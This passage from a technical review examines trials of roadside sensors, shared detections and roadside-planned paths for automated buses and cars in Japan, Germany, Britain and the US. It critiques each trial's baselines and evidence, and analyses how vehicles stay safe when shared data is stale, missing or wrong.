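The choice of baseline, by contrast, makes the benefit look larger. Without roadside data, the simulated bus always uses the lower speed, so it takes 26 s even when nobody is near the crossing. The 14 s saved in the best case is specific to this bus and this rule. A bus whose own sensors could confirm that the crosswalk was empty, or one with a less cautious rule, would gain less.

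### From the simulator to the street

The bus service was real, but these comparisons were not made on the road. They also measure delay and say nothing directly about crashes.

CooL4's *東京都市圏の公道で初！* (2026) ("A first on public roads in the Tokyo metropolitan area") announced that some of the shuttle's runs had begun Level 4 operation on 13 January 2026. The prefecture's public safety commission had approved this the previous November. The Kanto District Transport Bureau's *千葉県初！* (2025) ("A first for Chiba Prefecture") describes the approved service, which covered about 700 m of the route at up to 40 km/h. Only people connected with the campus could ride.

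Tsukada and Javanmardi write that by the end of the project a driverless bus was turning right at a busy intersection with help from sensors on the traffic signals. They do not say how long the real turns took or how often the bus could use the higher speed. CooL4's publications do not appear to include an on-road comparison of driving with and without roadside data.

The service also had little time to produce one. The University of Tokyo's shuttle timetable of 1 April 2026 lists the automated bus as suspended, with a restart date to be announced. It gives no reason, but the project had ended the day before. By then, Level 4 operation had lasted eleven weeks at most. The operation showed that a bus using roadside data could get permission to drive itself in ordinary traffic, but was far too short to show whether the data prevented crashes.

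Alternating between days with and without roadside data would give a more direct answer. A test in Sango, Nara Prefecture, partly did this. Trees and shrubs at the exit from a station forecourt there hide approaching traffic from an automated bus turning left. According to the Kinki Regional Development Bureau's *路車協調システム実証実験結果* (2025) ("Results of the vehicle-road cooperation trial"), the turn takes about 9.5 s, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 132 m, so engineers used two cameras to cover about 135 m of the main road.

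The bus ran for six days with the cameras and two without. The system showed the cameras' detections on a monitor inside the bus but did not send them to its driving software. The test could therefore check the cameras' accuracy, but not whether their information improved the bus's driving.

*目指すは自動運転レベル4！* ("Aiming for Level 4"; Shiokawa and Umehara, 2026) reports on three years of road tests in central Japan. According to the paper, many automated vehicles still need a person to take over at intersections with poor visibility.

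### Knowing when the light will change

CooL4 built on an earlier, much larger set of road tests. From October 2019 to December 2022, SIP-adus ran trials on Tokyo's waterfront, where carmakers, suppliers and universities tested their own vehicles. Twenty-nine organizations took part in the first phase and 22 in the second. Hiyama and Minakata report that radio units broadcast signal information at 33 intersections in the Odaiba district and seven near Haneda Airport.

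A broadcast of a traffic light's state can replace a camera's reading when glare, rain or a truck makes the light hard to see. The Tokyo Waterfront Area Consortium's *SIP FOTs in the Tokyo Waterfront Area Results Report* (2023) describes a run facing the glare in which a camera briefly mistook a distant red signal for yellow. On another run, a car stopped safely at a red light using only the broadcast.

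The broadcast also included the number of seconds until the next change, which matters most when the light is about to turn yellow. A car may then be in the dilemma zone, too close to stop gently but too far away to pass the stop line before red. A car traveling at v m/s, with a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²), needs v + v²/3.92 meters to stop. If the yellow lasts Y seconds, the car can cover vY meters before red. The dilemma zone lies between these two distances when the stopping distance is larger.

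| Speed | Yellow light | Distance needed to stop | Distance covered before red | Length of dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 4 s | 43 m | 44 m | None |
| 50 km/h | 4 s | 63 m | 56 m | 7 m |
| 50 km/h | 3 s | 63 m | 42 m | 21 m |

This is why the consortium recommends countdowns for roads with high speed limits and for intersections with short yellow lights. With five seconds' notice that the light will change, a car can adjust its speed before it reaches the dilemma zone. On one recorded approach at about 30 km/h, a car slowed in advance and then needed to brake at only 0.08 g after the light turned yellow.

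Such problems were rare overall, occurring in 0.5% of 29,728 passages through intersections. The consortium found 12 cases of a vehicle in the dilemma zone, 127 in which a vehicle stopped although it could have passed safely, and nine in which it went through although it should have stopped. Humans drove about two-thirds of all passages, and only 18% were automated drives that used the broadcast.

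Without a countdown, vehicles at similar speeds and distances sometimes stopped and sometimes went through, but they behaved more consistently with one. The consortium shows this in scatter plots but does not estimate the size of the effect. The participants also used different vehicles and software, so some of the difference may come from the cars.

The consortium recorded no accidents in about 121,000 km of driving. This is reassuring about how the participants conducted the tests, but it is little evidence of the broadcasts' effect. Even if the true rate were one accident every 40,000 km, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none over that distance. In addition, people drove most of the intersection passages.

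The waterfront tests include one on-road comparison with a clear baseline. A company drove an automated bus near Haneda 40 times with signal priority, which lengthened green lights or shortened red ones for the bus, and 40 times without it. Priority reduced the average journey time by 21 s, or about 4%, and the standard deviation by 12 s. The signals adapted to the bus, so the result measures the value of priority, not of better information.

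Many of the Haneda buses' problems had little to do with hidden traffic. The consortium analyzed 174 occasions when a driver took over from a bus that was following magnetic markers in the road. In about 80% of them, the cause was either a parked vehicle or a left turn that brought the bus too close to the stop line for oncoming traffic. For the left turns, the consortium suggested moving the stop lines, which is probably much cheaper than installing sensors.

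Participants asked for signal information across whole areas instead of at selected intersections, so SIP-adus also tested delivery over the mobile network. Hiyama and Minakata conclude that this could work, but that the predicted signal times need to be more accurate and the system needs a way to fail safely. The mobile network also carried simulated warnings of emergency vehicles, which arrived two to three seconds late, but participants still found them useful for deciding whether to make way.

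### Merging onto an expressway

A car joining an expressway needs a forecast of where gaps in traffic will be, so it depends more on other vehicles' behavior than a car approaching a traffic light does. The waterfront tests included an attempt to provide this forecast at an entrance near Haneda where merging cars had a poor view of the main road.

A sensor detected vehicles on the main road 148 m before the end of the merging area. A computer assumed that they would keep their speed and calculated when each would arrive. A roadside antenna then sent these times to the merging car when it was about 79 m from the same point. Both distances were shorter than the designers had specified, but the car's equipment processed the data in 0.6 s instead of the expected 1.3 s, so the car still had enough time to adjust.

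The system worked when traffic was steady, but when the main road was congested, some cars using the information had to brake or accelerate suddenly as they merged. This happened because a merging car receives only one forecast of when a vehicle will arrive. For example, a vehicle that passes the sensor at 60 km/h should arrive after 8.9 s, but if it slows to 30 km/h halfway, it takes 13.3 s. The forecast is then wrong by more than four seconds, and the predicted gap may have closed.

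The participants drove through the entrance 365 times, but only 17 runs were automated, and a few of those did not use the roadside data. That is too few to estimate how often an automated car would merge smoothly. The weakness of a single forecast follows from the design, so it is clear without more runs. Participants asked for continuous updates on vehicles' positions, and Hiyama and Minakata agree that a better system would need them.

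A British project called AutopleX tested continuous updates at Junction 15 of the M40 motorway in March 2022. *AutopleX consortium trials motorway merging with connected roadside infrastructure* (Baker, 2022) describes a system with three roadside radars. As the test car approached the junction, it received CPMs with the position, speed and direction of vehicles on the motorway. Software in the car combined these with data from the car's lidar and cameras to calculate a merging path.

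A human drove the car throughout. A screen showed a "ghost" vehicle following the calculated path, and the researchers compared the ghost with the real car for safety and comfort. One of the researchers said the next major step would be to connect the ghost's path to the car's steering and speed controls.

AutopleX therefore tested perception and planning, not automated merging. Drivers on the motorway cannot react to a ghost vehicle, so if the human merges behind a truck and the ghost merges ahead of it, the trial cannot show whether the truck driver would have made room. The University of Warwick's *New technology revolutionises motorway merging for autonomous cars* quotes the head of the research group as saying the project has "proven that these obstacles can be overcome". The demonstration does not support such a strong claim, and neither account gives figures for safety or comfort.

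The project recorded traffic at the junction for more than eight months with ten cameras and three radars. Researchers could use such recordings to test how long forecasts of a gap remain accurate, which was the weak point at Haneda.

### People and vehicles hidden from view

The CooL4 results measure time. Two American projects looked more directly at danger, one with a hidden pedestrian and the other with hidden vehicles.

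FHWA, the US highway agency, simulated an automated car about to turn left while delivery trucks hid a pedestrian on the crosswalk. A roadside lidar detected the pedestrian, and a roadside unit sent her position to the car. In the scenarios FHWA tested, the messages reduced collisions with pedestrians by up to 98%. The car also slowed more smoothly in most runs.

The 98% is the best result from scenarios designed around a pedestrian the car cannot see. Many pedestrian deaths happen in other circumstances, so the figure does not mean the technology would prevent 98% of them. FHWA does not give the number of runs or the collision rate without messages. It lists delays, lost messages and sensor errors among the conditions for future tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system would work under those conditions.

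In FHWA's Atlanta demonstration, which had more than 500 participants, a real car yielded to a pedestrian it could not see. The demonstration included one scenario with the messages and one without, but the organizers knew where the pedestrian would appear. FHWA reports no measurements of braking or distance from the demonstration, and the reduction in collisions comes only from the simulation.

In *CooperDrive* (2026), Qu, Chen and colleagues at Toyota InfoTech Labs in California report measurements from two Toyota Sienna minivans that they equipped with lidar, satellite positioning and radios. One minivan detected vehicles that the other could not see and sent it a list of them. The receiving minivan added them to its own detections, with no change to its planning software. The tests, in a complex urban environment, included turns and crossings at intersections with blocked views.

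The researchers compared the minivan's planning with and without the shared objects:

| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared objects |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time to a collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 0.312 m/s² | 0.060 m/s² |
| Shortest distance to the area of conflict | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety limit | 18% | 2% |

Planning software updates its plan many times a second, and the last row shows the share of these steps in which the minivan entered a conflict area or came too close to another vehicle. No crashes occurred. One bad encounter can produce many such steps, so the fall from 18% to 2% could come from only a few encounters. Qu and colleagues do not report how many runs they made.

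The braking figures also suggest that the encounters were mild. Even without shared objects, the required braking was about 0.3 m/s², far less than the 2 m/s² of a gentle stop. The extra 4.6 s of warning is more impressive, because a car at 40 km/h covers 51 m in that time.

The researchers used the minivans for the planning tests but tested detection and positioning separately on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. With errors added to the satellite positions, the average position error was 2.26 m at the lowest setting and 5.61 m at the highest. Matching the lidar data to a map of fixed features such as road edges and walls reduced these errors to 0.52 m and 2.12 m, though an error of 2.12 m could still place a vehicle in the wrong lane.

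The shared lists needed only 90 kbit/s of radio capacity, so a 6 Mbit/s channel would have room for about 66 senders before overhead. The time from sensing to a finished plan averaged 89 ms, close to the 79 ms for the same steps in the Tokyo prototype with a roadside computer. The vehicle's physical response would add to this time.

In CooperDrive's planning software, an object added by shared information can lower the car's speed limit but never raise it. If a message is missing, the car is as cautious as it would be alone, and if a reported object isn't there, the car slows down unnecessarily. The CooL4 bus, by contrast, speeds up when the roadside unit reports empty zones. This can save time, but it makes the bus depend more on the report being complete.

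The minivan also needs another equipped vehicle in the right place. In the tests, the researchers could put the sender where it could see the hidden traffic. On an ordinary street with few equipped vehicles, there would often be no such sender. A roadside sensor is always in position, but only at intersections that have one.

### The trials side by side

The trials' baselines differ too much for their percentages to be compared. Among the trials of shared information, only CooperDrive measured real automated vehicles with and without the information under otherwise similar conditions.

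| Trial | Setting | Vehicles | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooL4 right turn | Simulated intersection | One bus and surrounding traffic | Same bus, always at 3 km/h | At normal density, passing time fell from 26 to 21.5 s and blocked vehicles by 38% |
| Tokyo signal countdown | Public roads | Cars from up to 29 organizations | Drives without a countdown | More consistent decisions at yellow lights |
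| Tokyo bus priority | Public roads | One company's automated bus | 40 runs without priority | Average journey 21 s shorter |
| Tokyo merging | Expressway entrance | Participants' cars, 17 automated runs out of 365 | No matched baseline | Smooth in steady traffic, sudden speed changes in congestion |
| AutopleX | M40 motorway junction | One human-driven car | The human driver's path | Safety and comfort of a calculated path, without published figures |
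| FHWA simulation | Simulated crosswalk | One automated car | Same scenarios without messages | Up to 98% fewer pedestrian collisions |
| FHWA demonstration | Live event in Atlanta | One automated car and a stopped emergency vehicle | One scenario without messages | The car yielded to a hidden pedestrian |
| CooperDrive | Real urban intersections | Two equipped minivans and other vehicles | Same planner with its own sensors only | Planning steps that broke a safety limit fell from 18% to 2% |

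## What have trials shown when the roadside plans the vehicle's path?

A roadside computer that has detected a hidden pedestrian could also plan a path for an approaching car and send it to the car. Two research cars followed paths sent from the roadside at Tostmannplatz, a major public intersection with traffic lights in Braunschweig, Germany. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and FZI, a research center in Karlsruhe, built the system with several companies and call the concept Managed Automated Driving. DLRmagazine's *Autonomous mobility is researched and tested at the Lower Saxony Test Bed* dates the first demonstration to the end of 2025.

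Mizdrak and colleagues, who published the results in June 2026, believe this was the first time a roadside computer had prescribed paths to cars in a closed loop on public city roads. In a closed loop, the cars' actual movements feed into the next plan.

### From the car's goal to the car's path

Each car arrived under the control of its own software. The exchange with the roadside then went as follows:

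1. The car broadcast cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) with its position, speed and size. An additional part of the message gave a goal point a short distance ahead on its route, described what its automation could do and stated whether it was willing to follow outside commands.
2. The roadside computer combined this with detections from three sensor poles and two cameras high above the road, and with the state of the traffic lights.
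3. It predicted how everyone nearby would move and planned paths for the managed cars in the same calculation.
4. A roadside unit broadcast the paths, along with collective perception messages (CPMs) that any equipped vehicle could use.
5. The car checked its path for safety. If the path passed, the car followed it in preference to its own plan, which it kept as a backup.
6. When the car left the managed zone, its own software took over again.

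The system sends each car at most ten paths a second. According to Schindler, Dariani and colleagues (2024) in *Automated Vehicles Controlled by Smart Infrastructure*, the project originally wanted to send steering and acceleration commands 50 to 100 times a second. They calculated that an otherwise free ITS-G5 channel would allow only about 40 short messages a second, and CAMs, CPMs and signal data must share that channel. At ten messages a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m between messages. A path covers that gap because it includes the car's next positions and speeds, whereas a single steering command would soon be out of date.

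The car also has to turn the path into steering and braking. *ADORe*, by Maarssoe, Konthala and colleagues, describes the program that DLR uses both at the roadside and in its research cars. In the car, a planner uses the received path as a reference and calculates a version that that particular car can follow. An emergency stop overrides the received path, for example if the car loses track of its position.

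### Two equations for every vehicle

The managed cars affect how human drivers behave and vice versa, so the roadside computer predicts and plans at the same time. It uses the same two equations for all vehicles:

δ = k_ψ (ψ_ref − ψ) + k_lat · e_lat

a = k_v (v_IDM − v) + k_curve · |θ_ref|

The first equation sets the steering angle δ. Here ψ is the vehicle's heading, ψ_ref is the direction of its reference path, and e_lat is its sideways distance from that path. The constants k determine how strongly the vehicle corrects each error. If the vehicle is left of the path and points left, both terms steer it right. Once it points back toward the path, the terms partly cancel, so it straightens out instead of swinging across the path.

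The second equation sets the acceleration a, mainly from the difference between the current speed v and a target speed v_IDM. If k_v were 0.5 per second, a car driving 2 m/s above its target would brake at 1 m/s². The last term slows the vehicle in bends when k_curve is negative.

The target speed comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a common description of how drivers follow the vehicle ahead. In its standard form, the model gives an acceleration:

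acceleration = A [1 − (v/v_0)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s_0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB))

The driver wants to travel at speed v_0 and keep a gap of s*, while the actual gap is s. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance s_0, the distance the car covers in time T, and an allowance that grows with the closing speed Δv. A is the driver's maximum acceleration and B is the comfortable braking rate.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, 30 m behind another, on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Typical values might be 2 m for s_0, 1.5 s for T, 1 m/s² for A and 1.5 m/s² for B. If both cars are driving at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 m and the follower accelerates at 0.4 m/s². If the car ahead is driving at 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to 37 m and the follower brakes at 0.8 m/s².

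The planner applies the two equations to every vehicle, moves them forward by a short time step and repeats this until the end of the forecast. The results are instructions for the managed cars and predictions for everyone else. The planner assumes that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction, so in the forecast a pedestrian waiting at the kerb stays there and one walking toward the road never stops. Frequent replanning reduces the effect of these errors, but the planner cannot predict that someone is about to step out.

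This method is fast because each calculation is simple. However, v_IDM depends on the vehicles ahead, so the two equations contain no explicit rule for which vehicle goes first where paths cross. The traffic lights at Tostmannplatz determine much of that order.

Maarssoe and colleagues also describe a slower planner that treats traffic as a game. It searches for an equilibrium, a set of paths in which no vehicle could do better by changing only its own path. This planner handles conflicts more directly, but its search may settle on a wrong answer if it starts from a poor guess. For the Braunschweig trial, Mizdrak and colleagues chose speed and simplicity over the best possible plan.

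### Results from Tostmannplatz

The median time between sending a CAM and receiving the matching path was 49.1 ms, with a range of 35.5 to 68.9 ms. Each path starts from the position in the CAM, so a car at 50 km/h has typically covered the first 0.7 m by the time the path arrives, and just under 1 m in the slowest case, which a controller can easily allow for.

These times include two radio transmissions and the planning, but not detecting a pedestrian or applying the brakes. VITRONIC, which helped develop the roadside stereo sensors, says their traffic picture has a latency of less than 150 ms, so detection may take longer than the transmissions and planning combined.

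The car received every path that the roadside unit sent while the car was in the zone. This is encouraging, but a 20-second crossing would involve only about 200 messages, and even if none of them were lost, the true loss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The delay also rose during the published sequence, probably because a growing number of CPMs occupied the channel.

The cars drove gently:

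| Car and maneuver | Strongest acceleration | Strongest braking |
|---|---|---|
| CoCar NextGen, right turn on the road | 0.6 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| VIEWCar II, right turn on the road | 1.1 m/s² | 1.39 m/s² |
| Simulated car, left turn | 0.86 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² |

Safety drivers and passengers said they could not feel when planning switched between the car and the roadside. The two cars ran different driving software, which suggests that a path is a workable format for vehicles from different developers.

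Both road measurements in the table come from right turns, which in Germany do not cross oncoming traffic. The harder test of coordination was in simulation, where the planner guided four managed cars with conflicting paths through the intersection without a collision or deadlock. Smooth driving is also a limited measure of success, because a comfortable path could still lead toward a cyclist the sensors had missed.

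Mizdrak and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two cars at one intersection under favorable conditions. They did not deliberately interrupt the radio link, suddenly block a sensor's view or test in extremely dense traffic. They had no comparison system, and argue that comparing the planner with a non-cooperative one is impossible in a real closed loop. However, researchers in Tokyo and Ulm have compared repeated runs with and without roadside decisions, even though real traffic never repeats exactly. Without such a comparison, the Braunschweig trial cannot show whether the cars crossed faster or more safely than they would have on their own.

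### A learned controller on a Tokyo campus

In August 2026, Yu and colleagues published a trial that included a comparison, run on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo. Their roadside computer does more of the driving than the one in Braunschweig, because it sends steering and acceleration commands. It takes control once the car is within 25 m and the link is ready, and the car's own Autoware software resumes control after the crossing. A car at 40 km/h needs about 21 m to stop, so a zone this small suits low speeds.

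One of the two cars was real, and the other existed only in a digital twin, a computer model of the intersection that the system updates in real time. The roadside computer sent commands to both in the same way. Using a virtual car let the researchers test conflicts between cars without risking a crash near pedestrians. However, a virtual car has no real tires, brakes or positioning errors, so it follows commands more reliably than a real car would.

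A neural network decides what the cars should do. It first learned from inD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at German intersections. This training rewarded the network for acting like the recorded drivers. It also lowered the network's estimates for actions missing from the recordings, which provide little evidence of how those actions would turn out. The network then trained in a simulated copy of the campus intersection, under Japanese traffic rules. Learning from the recordings beforehand reduced the simulated training it needed from more than 800 episodes to about 250.

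During practice, the network tried to collect as many points as possible:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| All connected automated vehicles reach their destinations | +100 |
| A vehicle advances by 1 m | +0.5 |
| A collision occurs | −50 |
| Two nearby vehicles are t seconds from colliding | −2e^(−t/3) at each step |
| Steering or acceleration commands change abruptly | Penalty that grows with the square of the change |

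The penalty at each step is 1.4 points when two vehicles are one second from a collision, compared with 0.3 points at six seconds. The scoring rewards cooperation because the largest bonus requires every vehicle to get through. It also rewards early reactions and gradual braking.

For the comparison, the roadside unit still detected road users and sent the information to the cars, but each car planned for itself with Autoware. The researchers then measured how the system responded to pedestrians in a blind spot:

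| Measure | Each car decides | Roadside decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a decision | 74 ms | 42 ms |
| Distance to the pedestrian after stopping | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to pass through | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

Each difference is at least three times the variation that Yu and colleagues report for that measure, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. They do not report the number of runs.

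### Coordination or a different way of driving?

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to cooperative maneuvering. But the two systems differ in driving style as well as in who makes the decisions. A cautious driver and a bold one would stop at different distances from a pedestrian even without coordinating with anyone.

Most of the extra stopping distance probably comes from this difference in driving policy. The car stopped for a pedestrian, who took no part in any negotiation, and a lone car with the same information could also have stopped 8.5 m away. Faster computing explains very little of the 5.3 m increase, because a car at 20 km/h travels only 0.18 m in the 32 ms saved. Even that time saving may be partly due to hardware, since the roadside computer had a newer graphics card than the laptop in the car.

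The shorter passing time is harder to explain. Of the 3.1 s saved, 2.3 s came from a shorter stop. A car that slows down earlier reaches its stopping point later, when the pedestrian has less of the road left to cross, so it stops for less time. This too requires no coordination. A joint plan may also have prevented the real car from waiting unnecessarily for the virtual one. The published averages don't show how much each effect contributed.

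Two more sets of runs could separate the effect of the new driving policy from that of coordination. The first would test the policy by having each car use the learned controller separately, with the same shared detections. The second would test coordination by having the roadside computer coordinate the cars but keep Autoware's braking behavior and safety distances.

*Augmented Intelligence in Smart Intersections* (2024), related work from the same laboratory, suggests how to build the first version. In its design, the roadside unit learns from human driving at its own intersection and gives each passing car a local driving program and live detections. The car can then use what the unit has learned there, without the unit having to decide for several cars at once.

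Yu and colleagues also simulated three other Japanese intersections, with six connected automated vehicles among the 20 vehicles. Over 2,000 passages at each, their controller had the shortest travel times and the fewest conflicts. But in these simulations, the cars running Autoware relied on their own perception. The comparison therefore combines the effects of better perception, coordination and a different driving policy, so it is even less useful for measuring the effect of coordination alone.

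### Time windows in Ulm

*Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence about coordination. It describes an earlier field test in Ulm, Germany, with three automated cars in public traffic at a T-junction without signals. A server sent each car the earliest and latest times to pass up to two points on its route, at the junction's entrance and exit. These times set the order of the cars, as in a reservation system, but each car planned its own path and speed and checked whether it could safely keep to the times. The Braunschweig team's claim to be first therefore applies to complete paths, not to roadside coordination in general.

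In the test, one car was on the main road and had the right of way. A second was turning left across its path, and a third was joining from the side road. Under the normal rules, both had to wait for the first. If the first car slowed slightly, the other two could go at the same time.

The team tried two planners for finding such arrangements. One was an optimizer that predicted the next 15 seconds under different sets of priorities and scored each set by how close the vehicles' speeds stayed to the limit. Each changed priority carried a penalty equal to one vehicle standing still for a second, so the optimizer made a change only when the benefit exceeded the penalty. It considered only arrangements that would work whatever the human drivers did. The other planner was a neural network that represents vehicles as points and links those whose paths may conflict.

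The cars made 5 runs under the normal priority rules, 12 with the optimizer and 20 with the neural network. With either planner, the two cars that would normally have waited saved about 7 s each, while the car that gave way rarely lost more than 2 s. The net saving was thus about 12 s, or an average of 4 s per car. Average speed rose from below 5 m/s to about 7.5 m/s.

This is good evidence that changing the order can save time, because the same cars drove in all the runs. But the safety drivers timed the approaches so that the cars would meet, and the situation was chosen so that a small delay to one car would help two others. Such situations are less common in ordinary traffic. When half the vehicles in the team's simulations had human drivers, the planners carried out cooperative maneuvers in about a third of the scenarios.

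The simulations isolate the effect of coordination better than the road test because the automated cars used the same path-planning software and received the same shared detections with or without the time windows. Coordination still saved time, but the cars also passed one another more closely. The table shows the share of scenarios in which one vehicle entered a shared area less than a second after another had left it.

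| Who sets the order | All vehicles automated | Half the vehicles human-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Normal priority rules | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| Neural network | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Optimizer | 35.1% | 26.7% |

The optimizer saved slightly more time than the neural network, partly because it treated a gap of zero seconds as safe. Klimke and colleagues caution that these percentages indicate trends rather than exact risks, and plan to increase the margin. The neural network's results suggest that much of the time can be saved without such small gaps.

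The team did not evaluate these margins on the road. The three cars used different path planners, which the developers had not yet fully tuned to meet the assigned times. The server also did not account for pedestrians and other road users who do not keep to lanes, so its time windows did not protect them.

### What each design leaves to the car

The three systems divide the driving differently:

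| | Ulm | Braunschweig | Science Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roadside sends | Times for passing up to two points | A complete path with speeds | Steering and acceleration commands |
| Inside the zone, the car | Plans its own path and speed, and checks that it can meet the times | Checks the path, follows it and keeps a backup | Carries out the commands |

A time window can remain useful for several seconds, a path needs updating as traffic changes, and a steering command is out of date almost immediately. The roadside computer also needs more information about each vehicle as it takes over more of the driving. A rough estimate of how quickly a car can cross is enough to set a time window, but steering the car requires data on how it responds to commands, which can vary with its load and tires.

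The order in which cars cross may matter more for traffic flow than control over every movement. The Ulm server saved several seconds per car by setting only the order and timing. Neither the Braunschweig nor the Tokyo trial compared its method with time windows, so there is no evidence yet that sending paths or commands would save more.

The main argument for giving the roadside more control is that vehicles could become simpler. Schindler and colleagues distinguish "full" managed vehicles, which would have few sensors and could operate only in equipped areas, from "guests", which have their own complete automation. Both Braunschweig cars were guests. They had their own sensors, determined their own positions and checked each path before following it. A project manager at VITRONIC therefore overstated the result in saying the project had shown that a vehicle can be guided "entirely by external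 data".

Removing the cars' sensors would be difficult. Schindler and colleagues note that passing trucks often block roadside sensors mounted about 3 m high. A managed car driving directly away from a sensor also hides the road immediately ahead of it, where an undetected obstacle would be most dangerous. More poles can reduce these gaps, but a sensor on the front of the car covers the road ahead wherever the car goes.

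VITRONIC, which makes roadside sensors and would benefit from looser rules, says current approval guidelines are also a legal obstacle because they severely restrict the use of data from outside the vehicle. Such restrictions would affect a full managed vehicle far more than a guest.

Responsibility is also unsettled. *AP 1.2 Architecture* (Schindler, Weimer and colleagues, 2024), a working draft of the project's design, lets the car compare a received path with its own and reject it. It also includes a level at which the roadside controls steering and acceleration directly, typically because the car's own automation or perception has failed. The draft's section on responsibility contains only the words "Work in progress". A car can use its own sensors to decide whether to reject a path, but one with few sensors would often have to trust the roadside computer.

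## What keeps the vehicle safe when the shared information is wrong or missing?

When a roadside unit reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car slows down unnecessarily and loses a few seconds, but a pedestrian the unit misses may die. Because the consequences are so unequal, what a vehicle does with a report matters a great deal.

Some information, such as the shared object list in Toyota's test minivans, can only make a vehicle more careful, but other information allows it to drive less cautiously. The CooL4 bus turns at 12 km/h instead of 3 km/h when the roadside unit reports that the danger zones are empty. If that report is wrong, the bus loses the safety margin of the lower speed.

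Braking gently at 2 m/s², the bus stops in about 0.6 m from 3 km/h and 4.4 m from 12 km/h. If a pedestrian the roadside unit has missed steps out 3 m ahead, the bus stops with 2.4 m to spare from 3 km/h, but from 12 km/h it is still moving at about 9 km/h when it reaches her. Braking at 5 m/s² would stop it from 12 km/h in 2.8 m, but standing passengers might fall.

How certain a detection must be depends on the response it would trigger. If the roadside software estimates a 30% probability that a pedestrian is present, that is weak grounds for emergency braking, which could cause a rear-end crash, but ample reason to withhold a "clear" message.

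A missing warning is harmless only if the vehicle was already driving safely without it. *LAST-V2X* (2026) simulates three connected vehicles in a line. The first brakes hard, but the third is out of its radio range and can't see it past the second. When the second vehicle relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 s after the first, and none of the ten runs ended in a crash. Without the relay, the third took 3.52 s to brake and crashed in seven of ten runs. The warning could only have made the third vehicle more careful, but at that speed and distance the vehicle depended on it to avoid crashing. With a larger gap, it would not have needed the warning.

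### Unknown or empty?

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025), a white paper from an association of car and telecommunications companies, recommends that system designers give high priority to distinguishing areas known to be empty from areas with no information. A vehicle that treats unknown areas as empty could drive faster wherever there is a gap in coverage.

METI's 2023 report on CooL4 describes two ways to establish that a piece of road is free. Indirect detection starts with the area the sensor covers and subtracts the objects it has found, so any object the software misses is counted as free space. In direct detection, the sensor confirms the road surface itself, for instance by detecting a painted marking. Someone standing on the marking hides it, so that piece of road is not counted as free even if the software cannot recognize the person. Direct detection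 should therefore fail more safely, although the sensor could also miss a marking that is worn or covered by snow, which would slow the bus unnecessarily.

Coverage also changes from hour to hour. In the design METI describes, engineers measure a roadside unit's detection range when they install it. If rain or fog later reduces the distance at which the unit detects moving objects, the software shortens the range and treats everything beyond it as unknown. When a parked truck blocks the unit's view, the software also treats the area behind the truck as unknown. It marks parts of that area as covered again as it tracks other vehicles driving through them.

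This method relies on passing vehicles to reveal lost sensor range, so it works least well on quiet roads. Detecting a passing van also shows only that the sensor can detect a van there. A child behind the parked truck is much smaller, so the software would need a stricter test before treating the area as one where the sensor can detect pedestrians.

### When both sets of sensors fail

Adding roadside sensors to a car's own should make it miss far fewer pedestrians. Suppose the roadside unit misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the car misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case in 100,000.

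Heavy rain can blind both at once. Suppose a tenth of the roadside unit's misses have a cause that also blinds the car. The joint rate is then

0.0001 × 1 + 0.0009 × 0.01 = 0.000109,

or about one in 9,000. That is eleven times worse than the independent case, and the shared failures account for over 90% of it. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of the roadside unit's other misses, the joint rate would improve only to about one in 10,000. If they eliminated half of the shared ones, it would improve to one in 17,000. A different type of sensor may thus be worth more than a better version of the same one. Radar, for example, copes with rain better than a camera does.

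Two systems can also fail together for reasons other than weather. Low sun can dazzle two cameras that face the same way, and two detectors trained on the same images may both overlook a person in an unusual posture. An error in a map that both systems use could mislead them both.

The calculation also assumes that the car can see the pedestrian. At a blind corner it cannot until late in the approach, so the joint miss rate is the roadside unit's one in 1,000. The car's own sensors provide a backup only if it approaches slowly enough to stop for someone it detects at the last moment, which gives up much of the time saved.

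### Old, uncertain and faulty data

The simplest defence against bad data is an expiry time. The CooL4 data format gives each object a detection time and a confidence value for its existence. The bus could, for example, discard a "clear" message after 0.3 s, when three more should have arrived at ten a second. It would then need another 1.75 s to react and slow from 12 to 3 km/h. In that total of about two seconds, a cyclist at 18 km/h covers about 10 m, so the roadside unit has to monitor the approaches to a danger zone as well as the zone itself.

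Expiry works best when messages arrive at a known rate. As 5GAA notes, the receiver can then detect a broken link. If a roadside unit transmits only when it detects someone, a lack of messages could mean either that the road is empty or that the radio has failed.

The uncertainty stated in a message helps the car choose its safety margins. If a collective perception message (CPM) gives a pedestrian's position to within 1 m, the car can plan as if she were anywhere within 1 m of that position. This protects against ordinary measurement errors, but not against a wrong clock or poor calibration.

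The receiver would therefore benefit from knowing whether the sender's equipment is healthy. According to 5GAA, cooperative awareness messages (CAMs) and CPMs don't yet include the results of error monitoring or the condition of the components that produce the data. A roadside unit that finds a leaf on its camera lens could stop transmitting, or continue and report the fault. 5GAA prefers the second option because the receiver, which has to act, can then decide what the data can still be used for. For example, a blurred camera might still show that a truck is coming but no longer be able to rule out a pedestrian.

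A working sensor may also produce data that doesn't suit another vehicle's purpose. 5GAA gives the example of an adaptive cruise control sensor, which measures the distance and speed of vehicles ahead. Its blind spots to the side hardly matter for cruise control, but they could make its data useless to another car for lane keeping. The sender would have to describe these limits. To save radio capacity, it could do so only once, on first contact with a receiver, or send the number of a standard sensor class.

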